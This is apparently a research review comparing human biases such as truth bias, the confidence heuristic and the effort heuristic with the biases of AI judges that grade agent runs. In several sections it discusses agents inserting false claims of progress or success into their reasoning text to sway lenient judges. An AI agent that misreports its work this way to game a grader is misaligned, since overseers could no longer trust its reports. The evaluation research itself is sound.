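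GPT-4 behaved as McCoy and colleagues predicted. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable word sequence and 13% of the time when it was improbable. It reversed the order of a list of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. It also did better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, correctly translating 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin and 23% into an unusual form. They argue that tests designed for people tend to show what models share with people and miss what is peculiar to models.

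McCoy and colleagues didn't study AI judges, but their approach suggests an explanation of leniency that doesn't involve trust. In ordinary writing, an account of steady progress usually ends in success, so "pass" may be the more probable next word after a judge reads one. If so, the judge should also be too harsh on correct work that looks unusual, an error that psychology may have no ready name for. One weakness is that McCoy and colleagues left out the later stage of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. They expected this stage to matter less because it was much shorter, but modern AI judges have gone through it, and it could have changed how they grade.

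### Trust in testimony

People learn most of what they know from others, so they would learn very little if they believed only what they could check. But liars would exploit them if they believed everything. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people handle this problem with a set of mental mechanisms for judging what others tell them. This vigilance is compatible with trust, just as people can walk through a crowded street without fear of collision partly because everyone is keeping an eye on everyone else.

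Listeners can be vigilant about the source of a claim or about its content. A good source has to be both competent and well-intentioned, and whether someone is both may depend on the topic and the occasion. A dealer who knows a lot about Japanese prints may still give poor advice about the one they are selling. To check the content, listeners ask whether the claim fits what they already believe. If it doesn't, they have to doubt either the claim or the belief.

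Some philosophers and psychologists think that people accept what they hear by default and become critical only when something prompts them. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read invented facts about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care about the statements. When later researchers used claims that would matter if false, such as that a certain man was a good father, automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues still allow that people may lean towards acceptance, which they say "would not be irrational", since most communication is presumably honest.

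They add that communication is honest partly because listeners are vigilant. Sperber (2013) defended this claim in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, against a critic who doubted that vigilance plays so large a role. If Sperber is right, an AI judge can't safely adopt the human tendency to accept what others say. People's reports are fairly reliable because other people may catch them out. When a lenient judge supplies the rewards in training, an agent may get as much reward for claiming success as for achieving it, and its reports could become less reliable.

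A simple calculation shows how much a report should count. By Bayes' rule,

odds of success after the report = odds before × (share of successful runs that report success ÷ share of failed runs that report success).

Suppose that half of all runs succeed, and that 95% of successful runs and 60% of failed runs end with a report of success. Such a report is about 1.6 times as likely after a success as after a failure (0.95 ÷ 0.60), so it should raise the judge's estimate that the run succeeded from 50% to 61%. A judge that wrongly assumed that only 10% of failed runs report success would estimate 90%. One that ignored the report would stay at 50% and lose the information it provides. If only 10% of runs succeeded, the correct estimate after a report of success would be 15%, while the overtrusting judge would estimate 51%.

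On this view the error is the difference between 61% and 90%, and an ordinary paired test can't measure it. When a researcher adds a claim of success to a run, the claim carries no information about whether the run succeeded, but nothing the judge is given shows this. A changed verdict shows that the judge gives the claim some weight. To find out whether it gives too much, the researcher also needs to know how often agents make such claims after real successes and real failures. The judge's reliance on the claim is harder to excuse when the trajectory shows whether the run succeeded. If the record shows that a website rejected a payment, the agent's statement that the payment went through deserves no weight.

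People may be quite good at allowing for what an adviser knows and wants. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites recent research in which an optimal Bayesian model that accounts for these things best described how people use advice. But it also cites evidence that speakers can exploit listeners who fail to notice how the speaker is anticipating their reasoning.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of vigilance to seven language models. Each model answered questions, and a simulated user then disagreed with it, pushing for the right answer if the model had been wrong and for a wrong answer if it had been right. They used how often each model gave way in each case to calculate its sensitivity separately from its readiness to concede.

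Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling whether the user was right, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. They conceded to a mistaken user in at most 25% of conversations. Llama 3.3 70B conceded in at least 96%, whether the user was right or wrong. Stronger wording made little difference to most models and made the GPT-6 models less likely to concede. Citing a textbook, which the models couldn't consult, made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of the seven worse at telling whether the user was right. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the titles should have been better at telling the difference when one was cited.

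Basta and colleagues then told three models to change an answer only if a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. When the user claimed authority, Llama's concessions to mistaken users fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna conceded less often whether the user was right or wrong, and became no better at telling the two cases apart. This is indirect evidence about grading, because defending one's own answer against a user differs from assessing an agent's account. The questions on which the user was right may also have differed in difficulty from those on which the user was wrong. Still, counting only mistaken concessions would have made the instruction look almost completely successful on Llama.

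### What each view predicts

Supporters of these views have mostly not said what they expect of AI judges in particular. The predictions in the table follow from their arguments.

| Question | Inheritance | Working analogy | Separate validation | Trust in testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cue push people and models the same way? | Yes, in most cases | Often enough to make human biases a useful guide | Not necessarily, and a match would not show a shared cause | Yes, where the cue is usually good evidence |
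| Is the effect stable across models and prompts? | Fairly stable, because models learn from similar text | No prediction | Often not; small changes in wording may reverse it | It varies with the reliability of the source and the other evidence available |
| Where does it come from? | Human writing and human ratings | No prediction | Only experiments on models can tell; next-word prediction is one candidate | A generally sound habit of believing reports, applied too freely |
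| Do checking and warnings remove it? | Warnings help little; different training data help more | Human remedies are worth trying | Results from people are no guide | Checking helps; a general warning mostly makes the judge more suspicious |
| What is lost when the judge ignores the cue? | Whatever people would lose by ignoring it | No prediction | Unknown until someone measures it | Useful information, so the judge fails more good work |

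On the inheritance view, warnings are unlikely to help, because a sentence in the prompt doesn't change the model's training and because some human biases, such as anchoring, persist even when people have a reason to be accurate. On the trust view, checking differs from warning because a judge that opens the file no longer has to rely on the agent's word, whereas a warning that agents exaggerate doesn't identify which ones do.

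The inheritance view would be hard to defend if a cue consistently pushed people one way and models the other, or if a bias were missing after a model had learned from human text and appeared only in later training that involved no human ratings. Lukassen and colleagues' comparison of older and newer judges is already evidence against a simple version of this view, because several of the biases had faded or reversed within two years. Defenders can reply that later training removed the inherited biases. That may be true, but if training can add or remove any bias, they need to predict which biases will survive.

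The working analogy makes so few predictions that it is hard to refute, so the fair test is whether it is useful. If researchers found no more errors with a list of human biases than with an equally long list based on how models are built, there would be little reason to start with psychology. Jones and Steinhardt didn't make that comparison.

The demand for validation is a standard of evidence, so experiments could not refute it, but they could refute the expectation that human terms will often fail. For example, the term "truth bias" would be justified if a judge's bias stayed about the same across rewordings, predicted its errors on new tasks, and grew or shrank under the same conditions as in people. Researchers could test McCoy and colleagues' explanation more specifically by changing how probable a piece of text is while leaving its claims unchanged. If verdicts depended on the claims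 and not on the probability, next-word prediction would be a poor explanation of the error.

The trust view fails if judges give a claim the same weight whatever the circumstances. A well-calibrated reader should discount a report that the trajectory contradicts, or one from an agent that has often been wrong, and even an overly trusting reader should discount it somewhat. A judge that didn't discount such reports at all would not be weighing testimony. The view would also be much weaker if claims of success were equally common in good and bad runs, because a judge could then ignore them without becoming less accurate.

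## Whether confident or laborious answers sway AI judges as they sway people

Psychologists have measured how a speaker's confidence affects listeners, and computer scientists have measured how an answer's confidence affects AI judges. The psychologists compared confident speakers with less confident ones. The most detailed experiment on AI judges also included plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt, and when these are counted, the AI results look much less like the human ones.

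### Overconfident speakers and the people who believe them

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) uses a quiz to illustrate three different errors that psychologists have called "overconfidence". A student who thinks he got five questions right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her has overplaced herself. The third error, overprecision, is being too sure that a belief is accurate. When people are asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, their ranges contain it less than half the time.

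The first two errors often go in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. People have imperfect information about how they did, so their estimates fall between the score they expected and the score they got. They know even less about other people's scores, so those estimates stay closer to what they expected. Suppose everyone expects a score of 5 on a quiz and gets 2. A student might guess that she got 3 and everyone else got 4. She would then be overestimating her own score while wrongly believing she did worse than her classmates.

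If agents' reports followed the same pattern, they would be most inflated on hard tasks, where agents fail most often. But the speaker makes all three of these errors.

People who treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy are using the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the third the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made. The third experiment also suggested that students who enjoy thinking hard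 were more drawn to the overconfident adviser, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the preference.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that confidence can also hurt a witness's credibility, because a mistake did more damage to a witness who had been confident about it than to one who had not. In one of their experiments, as described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants read testimony about a car accident from two witnesses and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

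MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) concluded from two further experiments that people rely on confidence "in the absence of other information" because they assume confident speakers are usually right. Once people have evidence of how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy, they use that evidence instead. Other experiments suggest that a confident speaker loses trust when a claim turns out to have rested on weak evidence, even if the claim was correct.

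If an AI judge behaved like these listeners, it would favour confident answers over hedged ones when it had little other information. It would also penalise a confident agent whose earlier claims had proved false.

### Confident, plain and hedged answers

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a benchmark called EMBER to test whether AI judges favour confident answers. The five judges they tested are now old, so the results may not hold for current models.

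Lee and colleagues took the 20 expressions of certainty and the 20 of doubt that language models used most often. They had GPT-4o insert these into existing answers, favouring the more common ones, and then checked the results by hand. The insertions were not supposed to change whether an answer was correct.

The first part of EMBER contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's New Bing chatbot. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and decides whether the graded answer is correct. The second part contains 823 instructions, each with a right and a wrong response, and the judge picks the right one without a reference answer. Lee and colleagues tested all nine combinations of confident, plain and hedged wording across the two responses, and showed each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias.

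The table shows how often each judge marked GPT-4's answers as correct. An ideal judge would score 100 in the first three columns and 0 in the last three.

| Judge | Right, confident | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, confident | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% | 38.4% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
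| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% | 8.9% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Hedging had the largest effects. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the right answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged, while Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell by almost half. GPT-4-turbo instead accepted slightly more answers, right or wrong, when they were hedged.

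In eight of the table's ten comparisons between confident and plain wording, the judge accepted fewer of the confident answers. In the paired comparisons, all five judges did better when the right response was plain and the wrong one was confident than when both were plain, by 1 to 7 percentage points. Confident wording apparently made them less likely to choose the wrong response. When the right response was hedged and the wrong one was plain, all five did worse than when both were plain, by 5 to 30 points, and Llama-3-8B chose the right response only 46.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

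Whether AI judges share the human confidence heuristic depends on what we compare. In Price and Stone's experiments, one adviser gave moderate probabilities and the other gave extreme ones, so the closest equivalent in EMBER is a choice between a hedged response and a confident one. In that comparison the AI judges resemble people, since all five were 3 to 25 points less accurate when a hedged correct response faced a confident wrong one than when both were plain. But comparisons with plain wording in EMBER show that the judges penalised doubt and gave no bonus for certainty. We can't tell from the experiments with advisers and witnesses whether people do the same. If they do, "confidence heuristic" is a slightly misleading name for the human error too.

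The sensitivity and criterion calculated from GPT-4o's row of the table suggest that hedging made GPT-4o stricter and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its criterion rose from −0.27 for plain answers to 0.29 for hedged ones, and its sensitivity fell from 2.37 to 1.84. With New Bing's answers, the criterion also rose, from −0.11 to 0.16, but sensitivity hardly changed (2.23 and 2.18). Hedging mainly made GPT-4o stricter, which also made it better at rejecting wrong answers.

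This strictness can distort a comparison between models. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B choose between the outputs of a stronger GPT model and those of a weaker one. It chose the stronger model's outputs 58.6% of the time when both were plain, but only 22.8% of the time when the stronger model's outputs contained hedges. A developer using this judge would have rewarded the weaker model for not hedging.

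Some of this effect is probably not bias, because some of the inserted hedges come close to declining to answer, and one suggests that the answer is unlikely to be true. Together these made up about a fifth of the hedges. A teacher might well refuse to give a mark to a student who wrote the right date but added that they didn't know it. If GPT-4o had rejected every answer containing one of these hedges and treated the others as if they were plain, it would have accepted about 73% of GPT-4's right answers, almost exactly the share it did accept. But hedging reduced its acceptance of New Bing's right answers by only 6.6 points, far less than this explanation predicts. A version of EMBER with only mild hedges would show how much of the effect the stronger ones explain.

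### Why the human comparison doesn't show that people are immune

Lee and colleagues also divided nine people into three groups and gave each group the same 100 answers in one of the three wordings. Accuracy was 87.3% for both confident and plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Lee and colleagues concluded that human judges show no bias against expressions of certainty or doubt, and that AI judges may therefore be poor substitutes for people when answers contain such expressions.

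With three people grading 100 answers in each wording, the difference between 87.3% and 87.0% amounts to one verdict in 300. However, overall accuracy can understate a change in grading, because a grader who becomes stricter about hedged answers will reject more right answers and also more wrong ones, and the two changes partly cancel out. We can calculate overall accuracy for the AI judges too, by combining right and wrong answers from both GPT-4 and New Bing. Hedging reduced it by about 26 points for Llama-3-8B, 10 for GPT-4o, 2.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1 for Llama-3-70B, and left it almost unchanged for GPT-4-turbo. People were clearly steadier than Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, but nine participants are too few to show that they were steadier than Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-turbo.

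The larger problem is that every participant had the reference answer. The instructions told them to use it to decide whether the other answer was correct, so their task was mostly to check whether two answers matched. The confidence heuristic is supposed to operate when listeners lack such information. Price and Stone's students were judging forecasts, and participants in the witness experiments had not seen the accident. If the students had marked each forecast right or wrong against a list of the stocks that rose, an adviser's confidence would presumably have mattered much less. EMBER's human results are therefore consistent with MacCoun and colleagues' account of the heuristic.

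The people and the AI judges both had the reference answer, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect, and on this task the people were less affected than GPT-4o. Even with the correct answer available, GPT-4o rejected more than a quarter of the right answers when they were hedged. Someone who relied on confidence only for lack of better evidence would not make that mistake.

If AI judges used confidence as people do, hedging should hurt right answers more in the second part of EMBER, where judges chose between two responses without a reference answer. It did for three of the judges. Llama-3-70B, for example, lost at most 3 points when right answers to the factual questions were hedged, but 16.5 when the right response in a pair was hedged. For Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, hedging had a smaller effect in the pairs than with GPT-4's answers to the factual questions. This is weak evidence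 either way, because choosing between two responses differs from marking one as right or wrong. Lee and colleagues didn't give the second part to people, because participants would have differed in what they already knew. There are therefore no human results for the condition most like the psychologists' experiments.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Hiring is closer to the situation psychologists have studied, because there is no reference answer for a good interview. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports a test in which language models scored confident and hedged versions of interview answers. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, about a fifth lower. Every model scored hedged answers lower on every type of question, though the size of the penalty varied between models. The final hiring decisions also favoured confident answers.

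This result agrees with EMBER's on confident versus hedged wording. Without a plain version of each answer, it can't show whether the models were rewarding certainty or penalising doubt. It is also harder to say that the models were wrong here, because an employer might learn something from a candidate's tone about how they would deal with clients, whereas tone has no bearing on a factual question such as when jelly beans became associated with Easter.

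Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether an assertive tone sways five small open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The judges compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same meaning, so the judges had no good reason to prefer either. The researchers then made the tone of one summary more assertive without changing its facts, and measured how much more often the judges chose it.

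The increase was 4 to 11 percentage points when the judges gave a direct verdict and 8 to 14 points when they first had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, so considering these criteria did not reduce it. Tapwal and colleagues think that an assertive tone earns undeserved credit on criteria such as fluency.

These effects are fairly small, even though the setting should have made them easy to produce. Under the direct method the judges almost never declared a tie, even between equivalent summaries, so a slight influence from tone could decide many verdicts. Tone would probably matter less between a good summary and a bad one. The researchers also report no confidence intervals and didn't repeat the experiment with different random seeds, so the lower figures in each range might be little more than noise.

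The direction of the effect is more interesting than its size, because an assertive tone helped here, while in EMBER confident wording usually counted against an answer when the alternative was plain. The tasks, judges and cues all differ. EMBER's expressions state how sure the writer is, which adds nothing to a correct answer and may look odd beside a simple fact. Tapwal and colleagues changed the tone of the whole summary. A firmer tone can also make prose more direct and easier to read, so their judges may have been responding to good style.

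Neither of these studies used a frontier model of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Basta and colleagues' experiment, in which the GPT-6 models resisted strongly worded corrections. The confidence heuristic would predict the opposite, though the experiment did not involve grading.

The witness experiments suggest a test that would separate these possibilities better than another comparison of tones. An agent's trajectory often contains earlier claims that the record confirms or contradicts. Researchers could give a judge two trajectories with the same early mistake, stated confidently in one and doubtfully in the other, and then ask about a later claim that the judge can't check. People would probably trust the doubtful agent more, whereas a judge that simply favours assertive prose or penalises doubt would still favour the confident one.

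### Effort, and whether length is a sign of it

People also judge work by how much effort seems to have gone into it. Kruger et al. (2004), in *The effort heuristic*, showed participants a poem and told some that it had taken 4 hours to write and others 18. Those told 18 hours rated the poem more highly and thought a magazine should pay more for it. In a second experiment, participants tended to prefer whichever of two paintings had supposedly taken 26 hours rather than 4. Self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did. In a third experiment, participants saw pictures of medieval armour and rated it more highly if the blacksmith had supposedly spent 110 hours on it rather than 15. The effect was stronger when the picture was blurred, so effort, like confidence, seems to matter most when quality is hard to see.

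Later studies only partly support the finding. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first two experiments with participants recruited online. The result held up for the paintings but not for the poem, and a revised second attempt with a different pool of participants gave mixed results. The effect may also depend on the kind of work. *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) notes that most of the support comes from professional work, and tested drawings like those ordinary people make. It reports an "effort-derogation effect", a name that implies people thought less of the work when they knew about the effort. An AI judge that rewards effort would therefore resemble people in some situations and not others, so the effort heuristic is a rather uncertain model for an error in grading.

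A more basic problem is that experiments on AI judges usually change the text, by making it longer or including more visible deliberation. Kruger et al. left the work unchanged and told people how long it had taken. When the text changes, there is an effort heuristic only if the judge detects the extra text, treats it as a sign of effort, and gives the work a better grade for that reason. Most of the evidence concerns only whether the judge detects the extra text or what grade it gives.

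For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 responses by 25 language models to everyday prompts. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how verbose the responses were, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Averaged by model, the AI ratings correlated with word count at .87 and the human ratings at .44. Contreras describes this as an instance of the verbosity bias that earlier researchers found in AI judges.

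That claim seems too strong, because these judges were asked how wordy an answer was, not which answer they preferred. A judge asked about wordiness should pay attention to the number of words. A verbosity rating also doesn't measure effort or quality, and to most people "verbose" is a criticism.

The gap between .87 for AI judges and .44 for people may be smaller than it looks. The human verbosity ratings had a reliability of only .31, so their correlation with word count could not be expected to exceed √.31, or about .56. Dividing .44 by .56 gives an estimate of .79 for human ratings without the noise, not far from the AI judges' .87. With only 25 models this estimate is very rough, but much of the apparent difference could come from having so few human ratings per model.

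The judges in Contreras's study also rated how responsive each answer was, meaning roughly how well it adapted to the user and engaged with the request. This rating is closer to an assessment of quality, so it bears more directly on whether length earns a better grade. It was only weakly related to length, formatting and exclamation marks, with correlations no larger than .16, so the judges could evidently tell that a response was long without concluding that it was good.

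Tapwal and colleagues measured the effect of length by adding redundant but fluent text to one of two summaries. The share of direct verdicts favouring the padded summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, the same range as for an assertive tone. They suspected that judges reward length and then justify the choice by praising the summary's detail, and between 30% and 55% of the explanations for direct verdicts did use language that fitted the cue. A judge that prefers a padded text because it seems more detailed has misjudged its contents, but has not necessarily formed a view about how hard the writer worked. The explanations may not reveal the real reason for a verdict, as Tapwal and colleagues argue, but they offer no support for the effort heuristic.

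Earlier AI judges preferred longer answers, but newer ones seem to prefer shorter ones, at least when the extra length is the kind of padding that Lukassen and colleagues tested. If the newer judges took length as a sign of effort, it did not raise the answer's score.

AI judges could still use an effort heuristic, especially when grading agents, whose reasoning text can show long deliberation without adding anything to the result. *Gaming the Judge* uses the name for that cue, but justifying it would require a test like the one Kruger et al. ran with the poem. Researchers would show the judge the same trajectory, say that the agent had spent either ten minutes or ten hours on it, and compare the grades. They could then lengthen the reasoning text while keeping the stated time constant. If grades rose with the length of the text but not with the stated time, the judge would be responding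 to something other than effort.

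## Whether AI judges believe claims of progress as people believe speakers

An agent's reasoning text often contains claims of progress, such as that it has updated a record or found the right page. Such a claim is either true or false, unlike a confident tone, and a judge has some reason to take it into account. *Gaming the Judge* found that false claims generally moved verdicts more than tone did, and it links claimed progress to truth bias, the tendency to believe too readily. Most of what psychologists know about truth bias comes from experiments in which people had nothing to check a statement against, whereas a judge reading a trajectory often has something to check a claim against.

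The endowed progress effect concerns people's motivation to reach their own goals, so it has little to do with grading despite its name. The marketing researchers Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze described it in 2006, having tested it with loyalty cards at a car wash. Some customers needed eight stamps for a free wash, and others needed ten but received a card with two stamps already on it. Both groups had to buy eight washes, yet 34% of the customers with the head start finished the card, compared with 19% of the others. Nobody in the experiment was assessing anyone's work, so the result gives no reason to expect a grader to pass a run that reports progress.

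### How readily people believe one another

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell whether others were lying. In a typical study, each person judged 16 messages from strangers. The messages lasted less than a minute each, and half were lies. People were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, and judged about 56% of all messages true. The average d′ was .24, close to guessing, and the two recognition rates imply a mildly lenient criterion of about −0.17.

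The studies differed more in how suspicious people were than in how well they detected lies. In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. The share of messages they judged true was practically uncorrelated with the share they judged correctly.

The best-known explanation is truth-default theory, which Levine introduced in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014). Levine argues that people normally don't consider whether a speaker is lying until something triggers suspicion. For example, psychologists often have an assistant pose as another participant, and *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) points out that real participants almost never suspect it. People catch far more lies in lie-detection experiments, where being asked whether someone is lying is itself a trigger. They then consider the possibility but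 still lean towards "true", and this remaining tendency is the truth bias that experiments measure. Warning people about deception reduces the bias without removing it. People who are warned catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and overall accuracy stays about the same.

AI judges are usually told to decide whether an agent completed its task. This alerts them that the agent may have failed, but not necessarily that its report may be false. Their situation may therefore be closer to ordinary conversation than to a lie-detection experiment, and studies in which a model is asked whether a claim is a lie could underestimate how readily it accepts claims without that question.

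Levine at first saw truth bias as flawed or lazy thinking, but Levine now considers it useful, since most people are honest most of the time. Signal detection theory shows how strong this argument is. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the criterion that gives the most correct verdicts is

c = ln(share of statements that are false ÷ share that are true) ÷ d′.

With equal numbers of true and false statements, the best criterion is 0. If 60% are true and the listener's d′ is .24, the human average, the best criterion is about −1.7, which means calling more than 95% of statements true. A listener this bad at spotting lies should almost never act on a suspicion. By this standard, the people in the experiments, who believed 56% of messages, were fairly sceptical.

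Bond and DePaulo explain truth bias differently. They suggest that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because doing so is a serious accusation against the speaker. If that is the main cause, truth bias is a poor analogy for AI grading, because an AI judge can fail a run without accusing anyone of lying.

### Whether understanding a claim means accepting it

Levine drew partly on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who revived a disagreement between the philosophers Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes held that people can understand a statement before deciding whether to believe it. Spinoza held that to understand a statement is to accept it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, reasoned that if Spinoza was right, interrupting people before they can reject a false statement should leave them believing it. One of their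 tests was the experiment with invented Hopi words.

*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) describes a later experiment in which participants read about a criminal defendant and recommended a prison sentence. The reports included statements labelled as false, which made the crime seem either worse or more excusable. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 among numbers moving across the screen. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, these distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. Undistracted readers recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively, so the labels were evidently much less effective when readers were distracted.

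Sperber and colleagues objected that participants in the Hopi experiment had no reason to care what was true. That objection is weaker here because the false statements were directly relevant to the prison sentence, although no real defendant would serve it.

Another objection is that these results may come from guessing. Stel and van Dijk (2021) explain in *Response* that people without useful cues may make an "educated guess" that a statement is true because most communication is honest. A distracted participant who has lost track of a label and must answer "true" or "false" might make the same guess without having first believed the statement. According to Street and Kingstone (2016), Gilbert's account implies that the bias towards answering "true" should appear early in a judgement and then decline as people evaluate the statement. If people are guessing instead, the bias should mostly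 disappear once they can answer "unsure".

Levine has since compared truth-default theory with a rival that is closer to this second account. The rival theory holds that people weigh the available information in a Bayesian way and judge truth and falsehood by the same process. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) concludes that the two theories propose very different processes but make many of the same predictions about behaviour. Decades of experiments have not settled which process people use, so an AI judge's verdicts alone are unlikely to show whether it "believes" an agent. The guessing objection also applies to these verdicts. If the judge must answer "pass" or "fail" when the trajectory doesn't show whether a step worked, a pass may only be its best guess. Researchers could test this by letting the judge answer "cannot tell".

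### Lenient judges and undiscerning ones

Markowitz and Hancock collected nearly 1,000 judgements, in which people were right only 50% to 53% of the time. The models' truth bias varied widely, mostly because the prompts differed. Barkett and colleagues report that the three models together judged 99% of messages truthful when the prompt was neutral, 97% when it mentioned that the message might be deceptive, and 67% when it gave the actual share of lies.

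In their experiment with genuine and fake hotel reviews, Barkett and colleagues used the same three kinds of prompt with eight newer models. Each model judged 200 reviews per prompt, for 4,800 judgements in all. Four of the models were reasoning models, which their developers had trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. In the table, H is the share of genuine reviews that a model judged truthful, and F is the share of fake reviews that it judged truthful. The values of d′ and c follow from H and F.

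| Model | H, neutral prompt | F | d′ | c | H, deception mentioned | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .99 | .90 | 1.04 | −1.80 | .98 | .88 | 0.88 | −1.61 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | .96 | .93 | 0.27 | −1.61 | .98 | .92 | 0.65 | −1.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | .95 | .90 | 0.36 | −1.46 | .80 | .58 | 0.64 | −0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | .92 | .67 | 0.97 | −0.92 | .74 | .57 | 0.47 | −0.41 |
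| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | .86 | .47 | 1.16 | −0.50 | .39 | .20 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3 | .64 | .56 | 0.21 | −0.25 | .54 | .53 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| o3 (reasoning) | .75 | .41 | 0.90 | −0.22 | .74 | .25 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .58 | .48 | 0.25 | −0.08 | .53 | .50 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

With the neutral prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3 told genuine reviews from fake ones about equally well, and o3 accepted fewer fakes because it was less lenient. Haiku accepted 92% of the genuine reviews and 67% of the fake ones, while o3 accepted 75% and 41%. These rates give a d′ of 0.97 for Haiku (z(.92) = 1.41, z(.67) = 0.44) and 0.90 for o3 (z(.75) = 0.67, z(.41) = −0.23), with criteria of −0.92 and −0.22.

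GPT-4.1 is a more extreme case. It judged 94.5% of the reviews truthful and was right only 54.5% of the time, close to chance, yet its d′ was as high as o3's. It rarely called a review fake, but was usually right when it did. DeepSeek's V3 judged 60% of the reviews truthful. Its accuracy was almost the same as GPT-4.1's, 54%, because it could hardly tell truthful reviews from fake ones. A stricter standard could perhaps improve GPT-4.1's verdicts but would do little for V3.

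With 100 reviews of each kind, a d′ near 1 has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, and o3's apparent improvement may well have been luck. When a sentence mentioning deception was added to the prompt, o3 accepted 25% of the fake reviews instead of 41% and still accepted 74% of the genuine ones, so its d′ rose from 0.90 to 1.32 and its leniency disappeared. But the third prompt also mentioned deception, and said that half the reviews were deceptive, yet with it o3's d′ was back at 0.90 and its criterion at about −0.2.

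Other models reacted differently to the mention of deception. GPT-4.1's judgements hardly changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overcorrected, rejecting 61% of the genuine reviews, and its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less truth-biased, and suggest that working through intermediate steps interrupts a tendency to assume truth. In their main comparison, the three reasoning models judged 59% of reviews truthful across all prompts, compared with 71% for the three non-reasoning models. But that comparison leaves out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. With all eight models included, the difference reverses slightly, to 67% for reasoning models and 64% for the rest. R1, also a reasoning model, judged 92.5% of reviews truthful with the neutral prompt.

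They also describe the most lenient models as sycophantic, which seems wrong, because the prompts contained no opinion for a model to agree with. More simply, these models may have assumed that most reviews were genuine. By the formula for the best criterion, GPT-4.1's verdicts with the neutral prompt are roughly what we would expect from an equally able reader who thought that more than 80% of the reviews were genuine. That assumption is reasonable for reviews in general, but GPT-4.1 still judged 85% truthful when it was told that half were deceptive. Its mistake then resembles that of Tversky and Kahneman's participants, who ignored the proportion of engineers they were given, at least as much as it resembles gullibility.

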